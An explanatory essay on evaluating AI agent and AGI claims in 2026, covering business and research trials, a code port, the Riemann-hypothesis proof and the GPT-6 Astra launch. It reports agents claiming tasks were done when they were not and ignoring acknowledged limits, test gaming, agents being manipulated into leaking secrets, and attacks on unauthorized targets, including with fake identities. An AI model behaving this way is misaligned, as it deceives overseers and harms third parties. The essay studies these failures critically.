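In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave a similar job to a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. He asked it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, and he described the trial in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. The newsletter would tell them about upcoming parks and water projects before the governments asked for bids. Fable read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, worked out prices and a marketing plan, and began to schedule its own future tasks. It then asked for permission to request public records. Mollick told it to make a demonstration version instead, because he worried that it would take customers' money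 without giving them something worth paying for.

Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. But Luna and Mona also did reasonably well before they opened. Their troubles began with the daily work of ordering, scheduling and remembering, which Fable never had to do. Fable put the chance of success at only 20% to 40%, and some of the systems the business needed did not exist yet. Mollick suspects the business could work with a few hours of human help a week. That is plausible, but it is much more than 20 minutes a month.

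Mollick chose the task and judged the result himself, so this is one expert's impression, though he is well qualified to judge a business plan. He calls Fable "almost" AGI on a definition limited to intellectual tasks done on a computer. He also says we are probably not there yet if AGI means consistently running a business independently.

### Answering a research question

Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Those researchers, who had spent months on the questions, agreed to grade the agents' papers as conference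 reviewers would.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, its own computer, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate allowance for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators in advance, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

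The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own early attempts, but that the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

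The agents had plenty of warning from AI reviewers of their drafts, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. A researcher with time left might have started again, but the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start, including a length limit, and breaking that limit would have disqualified both papers. Kirgis and colleagues think compaction partly caused this.

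People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read. The last two changes could only have helped the agents. The bug handicapped them by forcing 14 restarts in one project and five in the other, each of which lost some of the agent's context. But the project with fewer restarts failed in much the same way.

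Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the leading researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the researchers also published the reviews and repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. Sol used more realistic data, but it spent its whole budget in about two days and made most of the same mistakes.

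In a trial of a newer model, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. Fable compared Colorado, which cut its company registration fee from $50 to $1, with Britain, which raised its fee from £12 to £50. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado and fell by about 17% in Britain. It found no comparable change in several later measures of business activity. Mollick considers the design clever and better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

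The paper was also 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Opus 4.8 had dealt with its critics in a similar way. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis and methods beforehand. Fable didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. Fable seems better than Opus 4.8 at choosing a question and pursuing it, but no human has fully checked the findings, so we don't know whether its answer is right.

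Companies report much more success with their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

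These claims are compatible with the two rejections. An agent trying to raise a model's score on a known test can use the score to judge whether each change helped, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at this kind of work. Their two research questions had no such score. They acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving known measures. If it depends mostly on improving known measures, agents could speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

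Outsiders also can't easily check the companies' figures. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Anthropic's strongest model, but Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Anthropic's 26% may be accurate, but it is self-reported and depends on how the company divides its work into pieces and what it counts as leading a piece.

### Porting half a million lines of code

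Some of the most impressive examples of long autonomous work come from software. In one, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting software means rewriting it, for example in another programming language, while keeping its behavior the same. The port ran to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To keep up, an engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours without a break, so nobody could have supervised the port by reading all of it carefully. The work was practical because Bun already had a test suite, a collection of small programs that each try one feature and compare the result with the correct one. If the old version passes a test and the new version fails it, the port contains a mistake, and the failed test suggests where the agent should look.

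Tests like these solve several problems that the agents had in the shop and the laboratory. They show the agent when it is wrong and when a repair has worked. Mona had no comparable check to show that canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich. Tests also remain available after compaction, and they make parallel work easier because each agent can check its own part.

A test suite still checks only what somebody thought to test. The new code could pass every test but be slower, less secure or harder for people to maintain. An agent might also find a way to pass a test without doing the work, as Sol did in METR's evaluation. The agent must not be able to alter the tests, and ideally some should be ones it has never seen.

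The port is strong evidence that agents can sustain a very large project. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that falls between the two, in which an OpenClaw agent built and released an iPhone app. That required more decisions than a port, but an agent can learn from the many apps people have already written.

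### How agents behave around other people

An agent that works for one person also deals with strangers, some of whom will try to take advantage of it. Shapira and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with email accounts, a shared chat server and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and were encouraged to try to break them.

The researchers often succeeded. Across 11 case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information and accepted false identities. Some passed unsafe habits on to other agents, and some used up computing resources in endless loops. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and never properly checked whether the secret was gone.

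In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. For an owner who isn't watching, this is probably worse than an open failure, because the owner may not know that anything is wrong. Like the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, an agent that misreports its work can do damage before anyone thinks to look. Checking agents' reports can help. In the research experiment, the agent in charge had instructions to double-check its subordinates' work, and it caught all five of the times they misreported results.

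Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that failed. Agents refused to help forge an email, recognized malicious instructions in a message sent to all of them, and resisted a manipulation attempt. The study establishes that the agent failures it documents can happen but doesn't estimate how often, since the researchers were looking for weaknesses and selected the most representative cases afterward. Its agents also had far more freedom than Muse, dots or Duet, which have to ask permission before taking many of the actions that went wrong.

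The agents often needed help even when nobody was attacking them. They got stuck installing software, and setting up their email accounts took a lot of human assistance. When talking to an agent didn't solve a problem, the researchers turned to a coding agent such as Claude Code, which was usually more successful. Because the agents mostly waited for instructions, the study is better evidence of what agents do with broad permissions than of what they would do if left entirely alone.

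In July 2026, after Wiblin had recorded his review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. People have cited the incident as evidence both that agents are capable and that they are unfit to act alone. Both readings are reasonable, because breaking into a real company's systems takes skill and the ability to adapt when an approach fails, and agents that use those abilities against a company that never agreed to it need closer supervision. The break-in is mostly evidence of ability in one field, computer security. It would still count toward AGI under most definitions, even though it would make an owner less willing to trust an agent with her passwords.

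## What breakthroughs in mathematics show about generality

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. His conclusion assumes that a system able to produce such a proof must be good at nearly everything else. GPT-5's uneven scores are a reason not to assume this about a model, even though it might be reasonable to assume about a person.

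### What Alpöge announced

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the following sum when the real part of *s* is greater than 1:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

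These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Claude had also tried to put the proof into words, but the draft ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

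### What the mathematician and the model each did

The work started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. In the note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he was combining two ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work toward a similar situation in the real problem. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced the calculus technique. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and by the end Claude had "far outpaced" Alpöge.

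Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. He hasn't released his prompts or disclosed his computing budget. Still, outsiders who have read the note think he mattered a great deal. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times article that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* excerpts.

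An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what Alpöge contributed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result along the way, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By mid-November, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude had helped produce a proof. But the model may have changed between the two attempts, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to him.

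According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, an expert, Alpöge, produced the proof in about six weeks, working with an unreleased version of Claude. Duet subscribers don't have access to that version or to Alpöge's expertise.

### How far anyone has checked the proof

Lean has a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about, so it would accept a correct proof of an easier statement that someone had labeled the Riemann hypothesis.

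The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both problems. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this definition exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. One day after the announcement, the communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

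Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. Some slower checks were still running when Sutherland posted these results. He notes that the proof of the broader "generalized" hypothesis covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

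Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which may seem circular. But the verdicts came from the checkers, and other people reproduced the results.

An AI could also exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of proving the theorem, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. He built a checker called con-leche, which is formally verified never to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked.

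Mathematicians who commented seem to have few doubts about the result. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" before the checks finished, and Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that he called the proof a historic milestone. The main complaints are about how Alpöge released it. Brian Conrad of Stanford said it was outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

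The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president said the institute hadn't decided how to apply rules from "a pre-AI era". The proof has passed an unusually thorough formal check, but mathematicians have barely begun to understand it.

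### OpenAI's results and FrontierMath

OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called this a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". It added that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by three mathematicians, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the work of both mathematicians and AI models.

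Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers on the same day, and the two sides have argued about credit ever since. The pair announced a stronger solution in November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, though he says he didn't understand any of them. Someone still has to confirm that each formal theorem matches the problem the manuscript claims to solve. To judge the model's success rate, we would also need to know how many problems it attempted.

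Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a fixed set of very hard problems, so it gives a success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems (97.6%) in a version tested in September, while the best score in July 2025 was about 5% on the original 50. Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is still very large. The result is also better evidence about the agents on sale than the famous proofs are, because OpenAI launched dots with Astra. However, an agent that can solve research-level problems might still make mistakes in simple clerical work.

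### Why proofs suit machines

Proving a theorem is an ideal task for a system that can make many attempts, because the problem is completely specified, failed attempts use only computing time, and a program can check whether the proof is correct.

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 30,000 independent attempts, and Lean could identify the correct proof. Without a reliable checker, the successes would be nearly useless. A reviewer who accepted every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones would, on average, accept three correct answers and about 300 wrong ones from those 30,000 attempts, so only about 1% of the accepted answers would be right.

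Many ordinary jobs have much worse reviewers than this, and some allow only one attempt. A café, for example, can't repeat the same morning 30,000 times to find out how much bread to order.

The same reliable feedback helps in training, because a company can reward a model for every proof that passes the checker. It also lets the model build on its own work, since a proved step stays proved however long the argument becomes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could digest the 17 million lines of code in one such argument. A similar number of unchecked business decisions would almost certainly contain serious mistakes.

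Before AI could write Lean, teams of volunteers had to fill in the details to formalize a major proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A formal proof can be far longer than the version people would write for one another, and it doesn't have to be readable. Claude's 250,000-page draft suggests that the model was much better at writing proofs that pass a checker than at explaining its work to a person. A mathematician who had proved a great theorem could normally give a lecture on it. So even within mathematics, success at one part of the job didn't carry over to another. People also found the research papers that Kirgis and Mollick's agents produced hard to read or far too long.

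### Musk's argument and LeCun's reply

Musk called the arrival of superintelligence undeniable in a post that didn't name a model or give any evidence, according to El Cronista (2026). His implied argument is that the best human mathematicians had failed at this problem for 167 years, so a system that helped solve it must be more intelligent than they were.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has a better argument for taking the result seriously. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign before AI solved it. That makes the result harder to dismiss than earlier proofs, which skeptics could attribute to AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Forecasters had also expected the problem to remain unsolved until about 2035, so anyone confident that some other task is decades away has a reason to be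 less sure.

Mathematics isn't representative of other work, even when the problem is named in advance. GPT-5 already scored all 10 points for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't have raised its total.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this might be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a famously brilliant move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas versions of the same Claude model also write software, answer questions and run shops. Musk could fairly say that Claude already has breadth. He would still have to show that its ability in those other fields is anywhere near its ability in mathematics, and Andon's shop is poor evidence for that.

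Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that AI still hasn't achieved "level 5" driving, which means driving anywhere in any conditions without human help. Companies have billions of hours of training data, he said, yet most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training.

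One user replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, which is a good objection to the 20-hour figure because a teenager already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours of data is 10,000 times as much. The teenager therefore still seems to learn far more efficiently, even allowing for abilities inherited through evolution. This makes LeCun's argument a serious one under Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiently.

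Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and called them superhuman. This is evidence against any suggestion that machines can't drive, although a taxi service in selected cities isn't level 5. Level 5 is a very demanding standard, because many people can't drive safely in a blizzard either. But the cars do little to support Musk's claim. The software that drives a taxi didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude doesn't drive the taxi, so these are two separate systems that each excel at one thing rather than one general system.

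LeCun's examples also raise the question of whether the definition should include physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out, and Morris and colleagues require only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet either definition without being able to drive a car. There is good reason to leave physical skill out, since a person who is paralyzed can be highly intelligent.

Some physical tasks require reasoning as well as a body. Loading a dishwasher involves predicting what will fit, what will break and what will fall over. Researchers could test the reasoning separately by letting a model control a capable robot, or a realistic simulation of one, and measuring how quickly it learns an unfamiliar chore. If the model failed where a person controlling the same robot succeeded, the lack of a body would not explain the failure. The question matters more directly for the definition of AGI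 in OpenAI's Charter, because a great deal of paid work is physical.

LeCun's reply is a valid objection to Musk if "superintelligence" means being better than people at everything. It doesn't show that the Riemann proof was unimpressive, or that the same model couldn't do most desk jobs.

### What kind of transfer would count

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. If he is right, the gains would extend well beyond mathematics, since software has tests and a bookkeeper's accounts have to balance. Companies could also make more work testable by writing better checks. But many of the agents' failures at other work involved things nobody had a test for, such as recognizing that a research idea deserved another week.

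*Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Anthropic could test both predictions by giving the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis to Kirgis and colleagues, who would set it new research questions with no automatic score. That version could also try the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. An older Claude would attempt the same tasks with the same harness and budget. If the newer model did much better on both the research questions and the freelance projects without special preparation, that would be good evidence that the ability behind the proof is fairly general. A large improvement in programming alone would mostly support Yudkowsky's narrower prediction.

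In a test closer to the original work, the model would explain the proof in a hundred pages that number theorists could follow, and graders wouldn't know whether a person or a model had written them. In another, the same model would work on an equally hard problem, either alone or with a mathematician who had no promising approach in mind. If it succeeded, Alpöge's steering would look much less important and the case for giving Claude most of the credit would be stronger, though the evidence would still be limited to mathematics.

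## Checking a product launch claim by claim

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it called the model the world's most intelligent and aligned. In its launch post, OpenAI supported this with edited videos, quotes from customers, 40 rows of benchmark scores and several statements about safety. Its president, Greg Brockman, also linked the launch to AGI. Some of this evidence is much better than the rest, so it helps to check one claim at a time:

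1. List the claims. "Best at computer use" and "better aligned" need different evidence.
2. Label the evidence for each as a demonstration, a customer testimonial, a self-reported score or an independent result.
3. Find the original source.
4. Check what the company tested, which rivals it included and who picked the examples.
5. Read the system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests, for qualifications missing from the announcement.
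6. Look for outside tests a few weeks later.
7. Write down what survives, which is usually narrower than the original claim.

Finding the original source matters because even careful reporters make mistakes on launch day. Forlini (2026) first wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Astra had scored 100% on a computer security test called ExploitGym. Fortune corrected the test's name to ExploitBench the same day. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

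| Evidence, weakest first | Example from the Astra launch | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | "The world's most intelligent" model | Almost nothing |
| Staged or edited demonstration | A person directing a computer by voice | The system did this at least once |
| Customer testimonial | A legal software company's praise | A user chosen by the seller liked it |
| Self-reported score on a private test | A 4.2% hallucination rate | Progress on something, if the company explains the test |
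| Self-reported score on a public test | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A specific claim that others can try to reproduce |
| Independent test | An outside firm's 59% on the same benchmark | The result holds outside the company, for those tasks |
| Independent records of real work over months, with failures included | None at launch | The system is dependable at that work |

One exception to this order is a company's admission against its own interest, which deserves more trust than its praise of its own product. For example, OpenAI disclosed in the launch post that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

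### Computer use

OpenAI called Astra the world's best computer-use model. At the press briefing, the company showed a video of someone sitting in a chair and giving a computer spoken instructions, which Forlini described as seamless but staged. The clips in the launch post are edited excerpts, according to a footnote. They show that Astra can do the tasks shown, but a viewer can't tell how many attempts OpenAI made or whether it left out failures.

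OpenAI also reported that Astra was faster than Sol. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long computer chores, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Astra finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol. But OpenAI had updated its harness at the same time, so the Mind2Web gain isn't due to Astra alone.

Whether Astra is "best" depends on which models it is compared with. OpenAI's table lists three computer-use tests but gives no scores on them for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier, which may explain the gaps, though OpenAI included it in several other tables. Claude Opus 5 was close behind Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

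OpenAI's own figures support only the claim that Astra operates a computer faster and somewhat better than Sol. Astra may also have been the best model available, but the launch post didn't include a comparison with the most obvious rival.

### Professional work and a customer's praise

In OpenAI's post, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, said Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", for example by pointing out unsupported assumptions. He didn't say how many documents Harvey had tested it on or how often Astra missed something. OpenAI chose which customers to quote and was unlikely to quote one who had seen no improvement. Harvey also sells products built on such models, so it benefits when people think highly of them.

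The quote is still useful because it suggests a test. A law firm could insert 50 unsupported assumptions into old contracts, then count how many Astra and a junior lawyer each find and how many false alarms each raises.

The other testimonials are even harder to check. Higgsfield, which makes creative software, said Astra used "up to" 20% fewer tokens than other models, a figure that describes only the best case. Jane Street, a trading firm, and Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, praised Astra's results on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't run.

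Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, published a broader set of results. Astra passed every requirement on 31% of attempts at GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, compared with 27% for Sol. This supports Grupen's view that Astra is an improvement. But Astra missed at least one requirement on more than two-thirds of attempts, and a lawyer with that record would probably not be described as discerning.

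Artificial Analysis also reported changes in Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In AA-Briefcase, where models work on simulated projects that would last several weeks, Astra rated about 90 points above Sol. If the usual scale applies, Astra would win about 63% of comparisons. In GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's GDPval, Astra rated about 45 points below Sol, so Sol would win about 56% on the same scale. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval-AA task, while Sol took 45. Astra may have stopped before its work was good enough, although Artificial Analysis doesn't draw that conclusion.

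One result conflicts more directly with the launch post's claim that Astra is OpenAI's best model for producing well-designed slides. In AA-Briefcase, Astra's work rated higher than Sol's for analysis, but Sol's rated highest of all models tested for presentation. That category may cover more than slides, so OpenAI's claim could still be true. Overall, the results show a clear gain on long analytical projects and a loss on some shorter tasks, which is narrower than the "step change in professional work" OpenAI described.

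### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. The last column below gives the scores in a later copy.

| Score | First copy, September 3 | About three hours later | September 4 | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
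| Sol, hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review | 5.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by last-minute changes but wanted companies to explain them.

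Cheating alone doesn't explain the record. All five scores in the table eventually returned to their first values, and other changes raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores in the system card because it had set up the test incorrectly. Still, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from about 10 points to 20 for part of launch day, although neither model had changed. A lead of two or three points in such a table is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

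A more basic problem with the hallucination score is that a reader who saw only "4.2%" could easily conclude that 96 of every 100 factual answers were right. OpenAI's post describes the test as one of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card gave barely any details about the test, not even the number of questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests factual knowledge, also found improvement. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know, and that rate was 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol.

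OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. This probably explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the post, since the two figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively. Customers may get weaker performance because Astra's default effort is medium. In November, Artificial Analysis scored it 52 at medium and 57 at maximum on its index of general ability. Maximum effort took 19.2 minutes per task, compared with 6.6 at medium.

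### How the benchmark itself can fail

A company can report its score honestly and still mislead people if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be broken, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. Still, the flawed problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark.

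OpenAI has also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken. Suppose that no honest solution can pass a broken task. If *b* is the share of broken tasks and *s* is the share of sound tasks that a model solves, its score is

(1 − *b*) × *s*

If 30% of the tasks are broken and reject every correct solution, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores only 63%, and a perfect programmer scores 70%. A score of 80% would be suspicious, because the model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It might have had access to the expected answers, or found a way to satisfy a bad test without fixing the program. In the real benchmark, some flawed tests probably accept some correct solutions, so these figures are not exact.

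OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and could gain by discrediting one on which a rival does well, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But SWE-bench Verified is public, so others can inspect the flawed tests.

Benchmark errors can limit scores even in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If the errors had affected the answer in only a quarter of those problems, an honest solver could have scored at most about 90% before the corrections.

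Contamination is a separate fault that occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI's audit found signs that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems. Searching for copied text catches only the obvious cases, because a model could also have learned from a discussion or translation of the same problem.

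Testing a model on material newer than its training data is a better check. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark. It scored 39% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026, after its April knowledge cutoff.

The 61-point difference doesn't measure contamination, because the newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the rules. Sol's score also fell on the new set, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when it ran into fewer of the test's limits. Astra kept a large lead, so its improvement in computer security seems real, but the perfect score is poor evidence that it can exploit any flaw it is given.

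Even a clean, correct benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning that scores get too high to distinguish between systems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, gets 95.3%, slightly more than Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents do technical jobs by typing commands, Flash gets 19.1% and Fable 5.1 gets 55.8%. Someone who looked only at GPQA would think the two models were about equally capable.

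When a test is saturated, a company can announce near-perfect scores that make its launch look impressive, but the next test has to be harder. OpenAI has already dropped two prompt injection tests from its system cards because they were saturated.

### Safety statements

OpenAI built a safety test after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

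On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited new alignment tests as evidence that Astra was better at staying within its authorized scope. Six days later, the company added qualifications to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now warns that a test result of no observed misbehavior is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services in unusually difficult security challenges. The strength of such a result also depends on the number of attempts. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%.

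The system card also includes a contrary result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its methods included using fake identities to get malicious code accepted.

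Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute didn't know how much this affected the model's behavior. An agent that attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake would be less worrying. But at the end of September, The Next Web reported further results from the institute, in which Astra, the newer model, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

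Tests of office work are more relevant to someone considering a dot, because dots launched with Astra. OpenAI placed models in simulated email, sales and project software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions designed to cause mistakes. With instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of runs and Sol in 8.0%. Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3%. Ordinary users should see fewer problems, because the test cases were deliberately difficult.

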